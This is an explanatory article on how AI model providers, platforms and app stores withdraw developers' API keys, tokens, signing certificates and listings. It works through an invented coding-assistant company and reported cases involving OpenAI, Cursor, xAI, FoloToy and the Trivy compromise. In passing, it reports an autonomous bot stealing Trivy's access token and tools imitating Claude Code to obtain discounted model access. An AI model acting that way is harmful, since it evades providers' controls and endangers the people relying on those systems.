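# Revoking a Developer's Access to AI Models, Credentials and Distribution Channels

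## What a developer holds and who can withdraw it

A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model relies on permission from other parties. The firm that runs the model (the provider) gives the company credentials, which its programs send with every call to the model. The maker of an operating system may vouch for the company's software so that customers' computers open it without a warning. App stores and model hubs, which are public sites for downloading trained models, distribute its work to users. Any of these parties can withdraw what it provides. It might do so because a thief copied a credential, the company broke the provider's rules, or a government ordered the cut-off.

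Strictly speaking, revocation means making a credential or permission invalid before it would have expired. A developer's credentials depend on its standing, which is the current acceptance by a provider, platform or government that the developer may hold access at all. "Developer" here covers people and companies that build products on models, as well as those that publish their own. Whoever withdraws access can cut off too much, which takes a working tool away from customers who did nothing wrong, or act too late, which leaves a harmful developer or a thief with access to the model.

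### An invented developer

Take an invented company, Brackley, which sells a coding assistant: a program that reads a customer's code and suggests changes to it.

Brackley calls its main model with API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with each request to identify its account. It has three keys, which stop working under different conditions. Suppose its provider issues the types of key listed in Anthropic's *Authentication*. The first is a personal key that an engineer uses on her laptop. It carries her permissions and stops working when she loses access to the organisation. The second belongs to a service account, an identity that an administrator creates for a program. The live product uses this key, which works until someone archives the service account. The third is an older "workspace" key that belongs to no person. Even after its creator leaves the company, it works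 until it expires or someone disables it, deletes it or archives its workspace. If Brackley removes the engineer who created all three, only her personal key stops working as a result.

Brackley also holds access tokens, which are credentials, usually short-lived, that let a program act within stated limits for an account or user. Many of Brackley's customers keep their code on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and each of them grants the assistant permission to read it. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, a user token for an app of this kind lasts eight hours by default, and the app then obtains a new one with a longer-lived "refresh" token. The user, the app's owner, GitHub and, in some corporate accounts, the enterprise's owner can revoke the user token sooner. So can anyone who finds it exposed and reports it, because GitHub does not require people who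 report leaks to log in.

Users can grant access to a model in much the same way. With OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, a user signs in to a partner's tool and can then separately let the tool draw on the usage included in their ChatGPT plan. A developer with such grants can use a model through its customers' allowances as well as its own account.

Brackley digitally signed the desktop app with a certificate from Apple. macOS checks that signature when someone opens the app. If Apple has revoked the app's authorisation, the user sees an alert that the app will damage the computer, according to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*.

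As a backup for when the main route is busy, Brackley also has an account with a reseller, a cloud company that passes the provider's model on to its own customers. Access through a reseller also depends on that second company's records. On Claude Platform on AWS, where customers reach Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, a request can be refused because of a fault in the customer's Amazon credentials, as Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains. The customer may also have to resolve a billing problem in Amazon's marketplace. Finally, Brackley trained a small model to complete lines of code and published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a public hub.

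| Holding | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can withdraw it | What the user sees when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three API keys | The provider, at Brackley's request | The provider's server, on every request | The provider; Brackley's administrators | The assistant stops answering. Brackley's program receives an error code, and the user reads whatever message Brackley wrote for that case |
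| Tokens granted by users | The site that holds the user's data, once the user agrees | That site's server | At GitHub: the user, Brackley, GitHub, some enterprise owners, and anyone who reports a leaked token | The assistant cannot open the user's code until the user authorises it again |
| Signed desktop app | Apple issues the certificate; Brackley signs the app | The user's Mac | Apple, on its own decision or at Brackley's request | On a Mac, an alert from Apple that the app will damage the computer |
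| Reseller account | The cloud company | The cloud company's servers and, in some arrangements, the provider's | The cloud company; the provider too, if its contract with the cloud company allows | Nothing, while the main route works. If both fail, the assistant stops answering |
| Model on a public hub | The hub's operator, which supplies the account and the page | The hub's server, at download | The hub's operator; Brackley | A missing page. Copies that people have already downloaded go on working |

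The relying party is the server, device or sometimes person that does the checking. The hub, like an app store, is a distribution channel, a place where users get a developer's work. Only Brackley can withdraw all five holdings on its own. The provider controls the keys and perhaps the reseller account, but it has no direct control over the Mac app or the hub.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

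Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, describes authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls the means of identification tied to an account. An older NIST definition also covers processes and devices. For computer systems, NIST describes authorisation as a right or permission to use a resource. Software usually grants or refuses this permission automatically.

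Anthropic's server returns error 401, an authentication failure, if Brackley's key is malformed, revoked or expired, and error 403 if the key is valid but lacks permission for the resource. A provider can therefore withdraw access by no longer recognising the key, or by still recognising it but refusing it access to a particular model. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* confirms that account holders can set permissions for each key, which makes the second option practical.

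Real systems don't always keep this distinction. According to OpenAI's *Error codes*, a 401 can also mean that the key lacks permission for the service the program called, or that the request came from a network address outside the customer's approved list. A 403 can mean that the request came from an unsupported country. If Brackley runs out of prepaid credit, it gets a 429, which has nothing to do with its standing.

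An error code is also a poor way for Brackley to learn why its key was rejected. Anthropic's *Handle Compliance API errors* says that one of the company's interfaces returns the same message whether a key never existed, was deleted or was temporarily disabled. Brackley cannot tell from the message whether it faces a typing mistake, a pause or a permanent ban, so someone has to tell it.

### How a signature shows where software came from

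A provider can check an API key on its server because every request goes there. A desktop app runs on a customer's machine, possibly years after the download, so the check has to work on that machine. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual way to do this.

Brackley generates a pair of keys, two linked numbers that let anyone with the second check signatures made with the first. It keeps the first (the private key) secret and sends the second (the public key) to a certification authority. The authority confirms Brackley's identity and returns a signing certificate, a signed statement that ties the public key to Brackley. For each new version of the app, Brackley computes a signature from the finished file and the private key, and ships the signature with the app. The customer's computer already stores a few certificates that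 its maker trusts. The computer follows a chain of certificates from one of these to Brackley's, takes the public key from Brackley's certificate, and uses it to test the signature against the app. The test fails if anyone has changed even one byte of the signed file.

A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the app since it was signed and that the signer had Brackley's private key. A thief with a copy of the key could also make valid signatures, and Brackley could sign spyware. Apple therefore adds a second step, notarisation. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, somebody in the distribution chain sends Apple a copy of the app, and Apple scans it for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. Problems can still come to light later, so the Mac also checks online whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate.

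Apple's documents differ on what happens when a certificate is revoked. *Certificates* mentions only that users can no longer install the affected Mac applications, while *Developer ID certificates* adds that apps already installed will not launch. At least one case is consistent with the second description. Tsai's *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* reproduces the account of a Mac developer who found in August 2020 that Apple had evidently revoked their certificates. Everyone who tried to open the developer's app got a warning that it would damage their computer, with a box already ticked to report the app as malware.

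### A stolen key and a distrusted holder

Suppose the provider sees many forbidden requests arriving under Brackley's production key. Brackley may be sending them, or an engineer may have pasted the key into a public file and a stranger is using it. The two cases call for nearly opposite responses, but the provider's logs may at first look much the same in both, because the stranger's requests also go through Brackley's account. OpenAI warns its customers that a thief with their key can run up charges or break the terms of service in this way.

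If a thief has the key, the credential is compromised but Brackley is still trusted. The remedy is rotation, which means replacing the credential with a new one for the same holder. In a planned replacement, Anthropic has customers install the new key, confirm that requests succeed, and only then delete the old one, so the product keeps running. After a leak, there isn't time for this. OpenAI disables a key immediately when it detects the key on the public internet or inside an app in an app store, and the product may be down until its owner installs a new one. Disabling the key first is usually the right choice, because the thief can use it for as long as it works.

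If the provider no longer trusts Brackley itself, disabling the key achieves very little on its own, because Brackley can create another on the provider's website within minutes. The provider also has to stop Brackley from obtaining new credentials.

Routine procedures mostly assume that the developer is still trusted. OpenAI advises developers who are unsure whether a key still works to generate a new one. A developer can hold up to five of the certificates that Apple issues for signing Mac apps outside its store, so revoking one may leave four that still work. Apple also has a separate address for developers who suspect that their private key has been stolen, and for Wallet passes (tickets and cards on a phone) it tells them they can continue with an additional certificate. These steps help victims of theft, but a developer whom the provider or platform has decided to exclude can also use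 them to regain access.

One person may also lose trust while their company remains in good standing. If Brackley finds that its engineer sold her key, it can remove her from the organisation. Anthropic archives her personal keys and does not restore them even if someone invites her back. Brackley still has to deal with the workspace key separately if she kept a copy.

If a provider mistakes a theft for misconduct, it cuts off an innocent company and its customers, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it issues the culprit a new key.

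### Suspension, revocation and the other ways access ends

Suspension is a withdrawal of access meant to be reversible while someone establishes the facts or corrects a fault. For example, the "Disable" control on Anthropic's keys makes a key inactive, and an administrator can later re-enable it unchanged. "Delete" is permanent, though the deleted key stays visible in the records.

Revoking a credential is usually permanent. GitHub, for example, cannot restore a revoked token. Anyone who revokes a credential by mistake has to issue a new one, which the developer must then install wherever the old one was used. With tokens, the developer may also have to ask each user for permission again.

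Expiry is an end date fixed in advance, and it does not imply that the holder did anything wrong. When customers create a key, Anthropic lets them choose a lifetime, with presets from three hours to 30 days, or no expiry unless their organisation forbids it. They cannot change the date afterwards or revive the key once it has expired. But a Mac app that Brackley signed while its signing certificate was valid will normally still install and run after the certificate expires, as Apple explains, whereas revocation stops it. Providers do not all separate the two terms, and GitHub describes a token that reaches its expiry date as "automatically revoked".

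Non-renewal is a decision by either side to let a membership or contract lapse. It takes effect slowly. If Brackley's membership of Apple's developer programme ends, customers can still download, install and run the signed Mac app. But once the certificate expires, Brackley can no longer sign updates, because Apple issues new certificates only to members. Brackley can fix this by rejoining, if Apple accepts it.

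Removal from sale closes a distribution channel, as when an app store delists an app or a hub takes down a page. The operator can later restore the listing. Removal does not by itself affect copies that people already have, and nobody can recall downloaded weights.

### The order of work

The provider first decides whether Brackley is no longer entitled to access or has only lost control of a key. If Brackley is no longer entitled to access, the provider lists everything it holds, because Brackley could keep using the models through one forgotten workspace key or reseller account. The provider then chooses how much to cut off and how fast, with options ranging from suspending one key for an hour to closing every account permanently. In an emergency, it may have to suspend a key before it has finished deciding, and this is the best argument for making suspensions reversible.

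The revoking party then withdraws the access and verifies that the withdrawal worked. Verification is a separate step because systems take time to apply the change. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user who logs out of all sessions may wait up to 30 minutes for the last of them to close.

The company that revokes access also hears the appeal. Tsai reproduces the story of a Mac developer who asked publicly why no human had reviewed the case. Apple restored the developer's account after almost 24 hours, and the developer thought this was possibly because of the public attention.

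## Deciding whether a developer has lost standing

A provider usually decides on its own whether a developer still has standing, and it seldom has to prove its case to anyone else first. It does need a ground that its contract recognises, but contracts describe these grounds broadly, and some involve no misconduct.

### Grounds and standards of proof

Brackley, a hypothetical company that makes a coding assistant, could lose standing in several ways. It might break its contract, for example by training its own model on the provider's outputs. Its assistant might cause harm that Brackley didn't intend. A company from a country that the provider doesn't serve might buy most of Brackley's shares, or Brackley might move its engineers to such a country. The provider might also distrust the people who now run Brackley and expect a breach.

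These grounds need different evidence. Logs can show a breach, a test of the product can show a harm, and a share register can show who owns Brackley. But nobody can prove today that Brackley will break the terms next year, so a provider that acts on that expectation has to base its case on what the same people did before.

Under the standard contracts, the provider decides whether a developer has lost standing. The June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for business customers grants a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services during the Term". This right covers building OpenAI's models into the customer's own applications, and it ends when the agreement does.

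OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a separate document, covers individual users. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, one clause lets OpenAI suspend or end a user's access if OpenAI "determines" that the user broke the rules. Under that wording, OpenAI can impose the penalty even if its conclusion is wrong. A court might still ask whether OpenAI reached that conclusion fairly, and ConductAtlas cautions that outcomes may differ between jurisdictions.

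Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, set a somewhat higher bar. They allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer that it reasonably believed was breaking its restrictions on use, one of which forbade building a competing product or training a competing model. Because the belief had to be reasonable, a customer could dispute what Anthropic knew and whether it drew a sensible conclusion. Google's general terms for its APIs, dated 2021, let Google end a developer's access at any time and for any reason, without alleging a breach.

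The law may not protect a developer who loses access. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers the provider drops.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI, in February. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit jointly released the model Grok 4.5 in July. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

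Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. The announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI described these 76 days' notice as the most its contract provided. Cursor would keep the existing models until then, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, most importantly Astra, which it was preparing to release.

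OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. It praised Cursor's team, which it had worked with for nearly four years, and based its case on two other companies Musk had controlled. OpenAI said that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The news report OpenAI linked to for the second claim is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI concluded that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to the terms.

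The admission is strong evidence about past conduct because the owner himself made it under oath. It is also relevant to Cursor because a coding tool handles many model outputs and Cursor's new owner trains a competing model. The Twitter episode is weaker support because the news report OpenAI cited for it dates from April 2023, and Twitter was a different business with different staff. Neither episode shows that Cursor's own people would have helped SpaceX misuse the outputs.

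OpenAI wanted to leave out of distrust, but it did not need to settle that question because its contract let it cancel after a change of control. To use such a clause, a provider has to show only that the company changed hands.

The clause probably affected the timing as well, because it gave OpenAI only a limited period after the sale to cancel. If OpenAI had waited a year to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right and needed some other ground. By giving notice early and choosing the latest possible end date, it kept the right to cancel and had eleven weeks to change its mind.

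Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, replied on X that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking (The Indian Express, 2026). He added that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He was defending Cursor's record, which OpenAI hadn't attacked. Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk answered, "I couldn't care less." He also called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy.

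OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. It extended the access temporarily when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build that week. Under the agreement, the tool would offer OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the deal included stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

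SpaceX still owned the tool in December, and the history OpenAI had cited had not changed. OpenAI's explanation was that the two companies' engineers had made "important technical progress" and that the new agreement controlled the use of outputs more tightly. If so, its doubts in August concerned a risk that better controls could reduce, and the threat of termination may have persuaded SpaceX to accept them. A less charitable reading is that OpenAI used the notice to bargain for a better deal. The public record fits both readings, since nobody outside the two companies can compare the old protections with the new ones.

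Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor went 96 days without knowing whether they would keep access. They could still use the existing models during that time, but had to wait for Astra.

### Three earlier decisions

OpenAI had been the excluded developer a year earlier. In August 2025 Anthropic confirmed to Wired that it had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. It said OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Wired's unnamed sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. The only public evidence was these accounts and Anthropic's statement.

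OpenAI did not deny the testing. It replied that AI companies routinely evaluate each other's systems, and it called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic then said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about how to classify the testing. A developer that tests a rival's model learns where its own is weak and can use the results to make it safer or sell better, and a ban on building competing products doesn't define where evaluation ends and product development begins.

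In September 2025 Anthropic adopted a rule that excludes companies based on their ownership rather than their conduct. It already refused service in certain countries, including China, and now also refused it to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argued that governments there could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Because Anthropic did not accuse any particular developer of misconduct, an excluded company could only dispute the facts about its ownership or find new owners.

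A numerical threshold is easier to apply evenly than a judgement about trust, but it leaves hard cases. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of Brackley. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company an indirect stake of 36%, below the limit. Yet it controls Brackley, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners and the holding company can outvote Brackley's other owners. Anthropic would have good reason to exclude Brackley anyway, since its stated concern was control. Because the limit is fixed, the rule also shuts out a harmless subsidiary with a 51% Chinese owner and may admit a company whose 49% owner has great influence over it.

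In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the toy maker FoloToy sold to the public. The bear ran on an OpenAI model. It had told testers where to find knives and matches, and it had discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy did not contest the findings. It stopped sales and announced a safety audit. Later that month, after what it described as a week of review and testing, it put the bear back on sale, and OpenAI's models were again available in its toys.

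Of these cases, FoloToy's had the best public evidence, because another tester could buy the same bear and ask it the same questions. The fault also had an obvious remedy, so suspension was more fitting than a permanent ban. The evidence for reinstating FoloToy was weaker, because the company had audited itself and taken only a week to do it.

### When the provider is also a competitor

OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it gains if Cursor becomes less attractive. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, wrote that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and that OpenAI strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative "harness", the software around a model that lets it read files and carry out tasks. There was also personal hostility. Earlier in the year, a jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI because he had sued too late. Anthropic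 had a similar commercial interest in 2025, when it cut off a direct rival shortly before that rival launched a major model.

Providers can reply that they are accountable for how customers use their models. OpenAI made this argument about Astra, saying that more capable AI brought "a new level of accountability". The argument is partly right. The provider holds the logs and knows its models best, and people will blame it if a customer does damage with them. An outside referee would depend on the provider for most of the evidence. These are reasons why the provider must make a decision, but they don't make it impartial.

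One way to test a provider's motive is to compare its actions with the danger it describes. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which was not a competitor, within days. It left Cursor with the existing models for 76 days, which does not fit well with a fear of imminent misuse, but an immediate cut-off would have hurt Cursor's users most, and OpenAI said it wanted to spare them. Withholding Astra fits a fear of misuse and a wish to favor OpenAI's own coding tool equally well, since either could lead a provider to withhold its most capable model first. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, which counts against both explanations because the outputs would still have reached Cursor and its users would still have had the models.

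Other providers' reactions don't settle the question either. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had access to the same public record about Musk's companies and evidently did not consider it disqualifying. But it also had a partnership with SpaceX and stood to win the customers OpenAI was giving up, so its judgement was no more disinterested than OpenAI's.

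The conflict of interest is real. It doesn't show that either decision was wrong, but it is a good reason to ask more of a provider when the developer is a rival. The provider should identify the term and the conduct at issue, show the developer the evidence, and give the decision to staff who have no responsibility for the competing product. It should also say what would restore the developer's standing. OpenAI published its reasons and linked to supporting news reports, which is more than the contracts described above require. It did not say in its August notice how SpaceX could keep access, although the December agreement suggests that there was a way.

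### How much an automated flag proves

Senior executives probably considered each of the cases above. A provider with a million accounts can't review most of them that way, so it needs software to pick out the suspicious ones.

Suppose that 1,000 of the million accounts are abusive. A detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sounds accurate, but most of the accounts it flags are innocent:

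| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged accounts, or 9%, are abusive. The detector rarely flags an innocent account, but there are 999 innocent accounts for every abusive one. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about ten innocent developers for each abusive one.

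The 9% depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the million accounts were abusive, the same detector would correctly flag 9,900 and wrongly flag 9,900, so half its flags would be correct. A provider can therefore act on flags more readily in groups of accounts where it has already found a lot of abuse. It could also improve the detector. With the original 1,000 abusive accounts, the share of non-abusive accounts wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

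Human review helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 95% of the abusive accounts flagged and 95% of the innocent ones. The reviewer would confirm about 940 abusive accounts and 500 innocent ones, so roughly a third of the developers cut off would still be innocent. If a second, equally good reviewer independently checked every confirmed case, about 890 abusive accounts and 25 innocent ones would remain, and 97% of the cut-offs would be correct. But the two reviewers together would have cleared almost 100 abusive accounts that the detector had caught.

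At 15 minutes per account, the first round of review alone would also take 2,745 hours, or nearly 400 seven-hour working days. Abusive accounts keep their access until they are reviewed, so a provider may be tempted to suspend every flagged account before reviewing it.

On the same figures, suspending everyone at once interrupts 9,990 innocent accounts, while waiting leaves 990 abusive ones active. Suspending first therefore does less harm only if the average abusive account would do more than about ten times as much damage during the wait as a wrongful suspension does to an innocent developer and its customers. Attempts to build a weapon might well meet that test, but spam probably wouldn't, particularly if the wrongly suspended developer has thousands of customers.

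The calculation for two reviewers assumes that their mistakes are independent, but in practice they may not be. For example, a company that tests its clients' security sends requests that look like an attacker's, so the detector flags it. Two reviewers who see only the flagged requests are both likely to mistake the company for an attacker too. To do better, they need information that the detector didn't have, such as the company's contracts with its clients or its explanation of what it was doing.

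## Finding every route to the models, including resellers and new accounts

Suppose the provider has reviewed Brackley's case and decided to exclude the company. It now needs a list of every route Brackley has to the model. API keys are the easiest to find because they are in the provider's database, but a list of keys omits the people who can create new ones and any access Brackley buys from someone else. It is safer to start from the legal entity that signed the contract and work outwards.

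### Drawing up the list

The investigator can build the list as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a company, person, account, program or credential. A link means that one point owns, uses, reads or can create another. The investigator starts at Brackley, follows every link, and repeats this from each new point until nothing new turns up. The result might look like this:

- Brackley → its organisation → the production project → a service account → the live product's key
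- Brackley → its organisation → the test project → the old workspace key
- Brackley → its organisation → an engineer's staff account → her personal key
- Brackley → its organisation → an administrator's staff account → any key he creates tomorrow
- Brackley → its customers → tokens they have granted → the usage included in their own plans
- Brackley → its account with a cloud company → a cloud credential → the same model
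- Brackley → a subsidiary → a second organisation → that organisation's keys
- Brackley → an automated agent → the company's store of passwords and keys → whatever the store contains

An organisation here is a customer's top-level account with the provider, and a project is a part of that account with its own keys. The agent is a program that uses a model to do tasks unattended, such as fixing bugs overnight.

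The provider can find the first four routes in its own records, and the fifth too if it issued the tokens. It needs a company register to find the subsidiary and the cloud company's help to find the cloud account. Only Brackley knows what its agent can read. Brackley may well cooperate if it hopes to get its access back, but a developer that expects a permanent ban has little reason to.

Suppose the provider misses only the cloud account. It closes Brackley's organisation, and every key in it stops working. Brackley's software already switches to the cloud company when the main route is busy, so it does the same when the main route returns an error. The customers notice nothing, and nobody at Brackley has to act. Brackley's traffic falls to zero in the provider's logs, just as it would if the withdrawal had succeeded.

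A provider that searches fairly thoroughly can still miss a route. If it has a 95% chance of finding each of the eight routes, and the chances are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of finding them all, so it leaves at least one open about a third of the time. With a 99% chance for each route, the chance of finding all eight rises to about 92%. In practice, most of the routes a provider misses are probably outside its own systems, so searching its own database more thoroughly helps less than these figures suggest.

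The provider can also check the list against the last few months of requests. It picks out the requests that look like Brackley's, finds the credential used for each, and traces that credential to an owner. If a credential isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. This check works only for requests that reach the provider's own servers.

The provider should deal with the administrator's account and the agent before the keys or at the same time, because the administrator can create new keys and the agent can read anything added to the store.

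### How an attacker returned to Trivy

In March 2026, the security company Aqua Security suffered harm after it removed only some of a thief's access to its systems. Removing a thief is a different problem from excluding a customer, but both require finding every credential that gives access.

Aqua maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their product. In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation to steal a privileged access token. StepSecurity attributes the theft to an autonomous bot, which used the token on 28 February to take over the project's repository and delete its old releases.

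Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes what happened next. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and rotated its credentials, but the rotation "was not fully comprehensive", and the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. On 19 March the attacker used that access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code. Companies that thought they were running a familiar version ran the attacker's program instead. The attacker also made a compromised service account publish a malicious release of Trivy itself. The team announced safe versions on 20 March. Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

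Aqua confirms that it failed to replace all the credentials. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, adds that the team did not revoke them all at once, and that the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to copy the new ones. Snyk, another security company, quotes the Trivy team's admission that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

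A team that has listed every credential can still fail if it replaces secrets before revoking a token that can read them. Suppose a thief holds a token that can read a store of ten secrets. The team replaces five of them on Monday, and on Tuesday the thief copies the five replacements. On Wednesday the team revokes the token and finishes the rest of its list, but the thief still has five working credentials.

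A correction in BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later Trivy Compromise Act II* fits this explanation. The company first reported that nobody had replaced the service account's token. It withdrew the claim after a researcher noticed that one of Trivy's scheduled jobs had failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then started working again. This is consistent with someone revoking the old token and installing a new one a day later. Nobody has shown publicly which credential the attacker used on 19 March. It could have been an old one the team overlooked or a new one the attacker had copied.

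A team can avoid this by first revoking anything that can read or create other credentials, or by revoking everything at once. Both options interrupt legitimate work, as the six failed jobs suggest.

The team also had trouble judging when it had finished. Aqua dates its containment of the second attack to 20:38 UTC on 19 March. But GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists the component with the redirected labels as exposed until about 05:40 the next morning, nine hours later. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers about images they downloaded as late as 23 March.

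Trivy's users also had to list their own exposed secrets. The malicious code collected API tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that ran it, and Aqua told users to treat every secret those machines could reach as exposed. A model provider whose customers used Trivy might therefore have found many stolen keys belonging to companies that had done nothing wrong. After such a theft, the investigator has to trace what the thief could read, which matters much more than who owns what.

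### What a provider sees through a cloud company

When Brackley buys access to a model from a cloud company, the cloud company signs Brackley up, issues its credentials and bills it. How much the model's maker sees depends on who runs the model.

Amazon Bedrock offered models from many makers, which Amazon ran on its own servers. As of 2025, Amazon assured users in its documentation that the makers could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft gave a similar assurance about the OpenAI models in its catalogue, Foundry. But when Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model and processed the requests, while Microsoft handled the billing. Google ran Claude on its own servers. These arrangements change often, so a provider needs to check the current contract for each cloud and model.

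| Route | Who knows the customer | Whose terms apply | Who runs the model | Who must apply a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the provider | The provider | The provider's | The provider | The provider |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, 2025 | Amazon | Amazon's and Anthropic's | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, 2025 | Google | Google's and Anthropic's | Google | Google |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft |
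| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, late 2025 | Microsoft, as the seller | Microsoft's for the purchase, Anthropic's for the model | Anthropic | Microsoft, or Anthropic if it can identify the account |
| An application's built-in access | The application | The application's, within limits set by the provider | The provider or a cloud | The application, unless the provider can tell its users apart |
| A user's own API key inside an application | The provider | The provider's, and the application's for the tool | The provider | The provider |

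A customer on Bedrock could break Anthropic's terms in a conversation that Anthropic never saw. Amazon reserved the right to question customers about their compliance with a model maker's rules and to suspend those that would not comply. But Amazon would not know what Brackley did, or that Anthropic had banned Brackley from its own service last week, unless Anthropic told it. Anthropic, in turn, would need Amazon to identify Brackley's account.

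Even when the provider tells the cloud company, matching the names can be hard. Brackley's cloud account may be in the name of its parent company, or of a consultancy that set it up and passes on the bill. The consultancy may have bought through a larger reseller, in which case the cloud company does not know Brackley's name. The provider then has to send its notice down a chain of contracts, and each company must be willing to act on it. A provider can require resellers in advance to cut off named customers by a deadline, and to impose the same duty on their own resellers.

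### xAI and Claude inside Cursor

An application such as Cursor is also a kind of reseller. It pays the provider for the model and serves it to its own users, who may never open an account with the provider. The provider can read the requests, but without further information it can't tell which user sent each one. OpenAI and Anthropic both let an application label each request with a code for the user who sent it. A provider can then notice that one user is misusing the model without learning who that user is or who employs them.

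In January 2026, engineers at xAI lost access to Claude in Cursor. The reporter Kylie Robison, who broke the story, obtained an email to staff from xAI co-founder Tony Wu. Wu wrote that the company would "get a hit on productivity" but that the loss would push it to develop its own coding tools, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*. Storyboard18 adds that Wu attributed the change to a new Anthropic policy for its major competitors. Anthropic probably acted under its ban on building competing products. Cursor kept its access to Claude.

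Neither report explains how the block worked. Someone had to distinguish xAI's engineers from Cursor's other users, and Cursor was best placed to do so because a company that buys Cursor for its staff normally pays through a shared account. If Cursor applied the block, it would probably have missed any xAI engineer who paid for a personal subscription. The provider could ask Cursor to look for such engineers, but Cursor would then have to investigate where its individual customers work.

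Anthropic had handled a similar problem much more broadly in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic blocked Windsurf from Claude, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. That was easier to enforce because Anthropic had to restrict only one customer, but it also affected Windsurf users who had nothing to do with OpenAI. Blocking only xAI's staff inside Cursor spared other users, but it depended on someone being able to identify those staff.

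By August SpaceX owned both xAI and Cursor, so Cursor, the company best placed to keep xAI's engineers from using Claude, now belonged to the same group as xAI. Anthropic may have lifted the restriction by then, and there is no sign that Cursor evaded it. But a provider that relies on an application to enforce a ban should review that arrangement whenever the application changes owners.

Applications can also reach a model through their users' subscriptions. According to Storyboard18, Anthropic tightened its technical controls around the same time because some outside tools were imitating Claude Code, its coding tool, to get Claude at discounted rates. These requests arrive under an ordinary user's account, so listing the developer's own keys would not reveal them.

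### The routes left open in Cursor

After OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, press reports correctly said that users would still have other ways to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI published instructions for three. Users could use their own API keys, install an extension that runs Codex inside Cursor, or connect Cursor to an account with Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or another gateway, a service that passes requests on to models.

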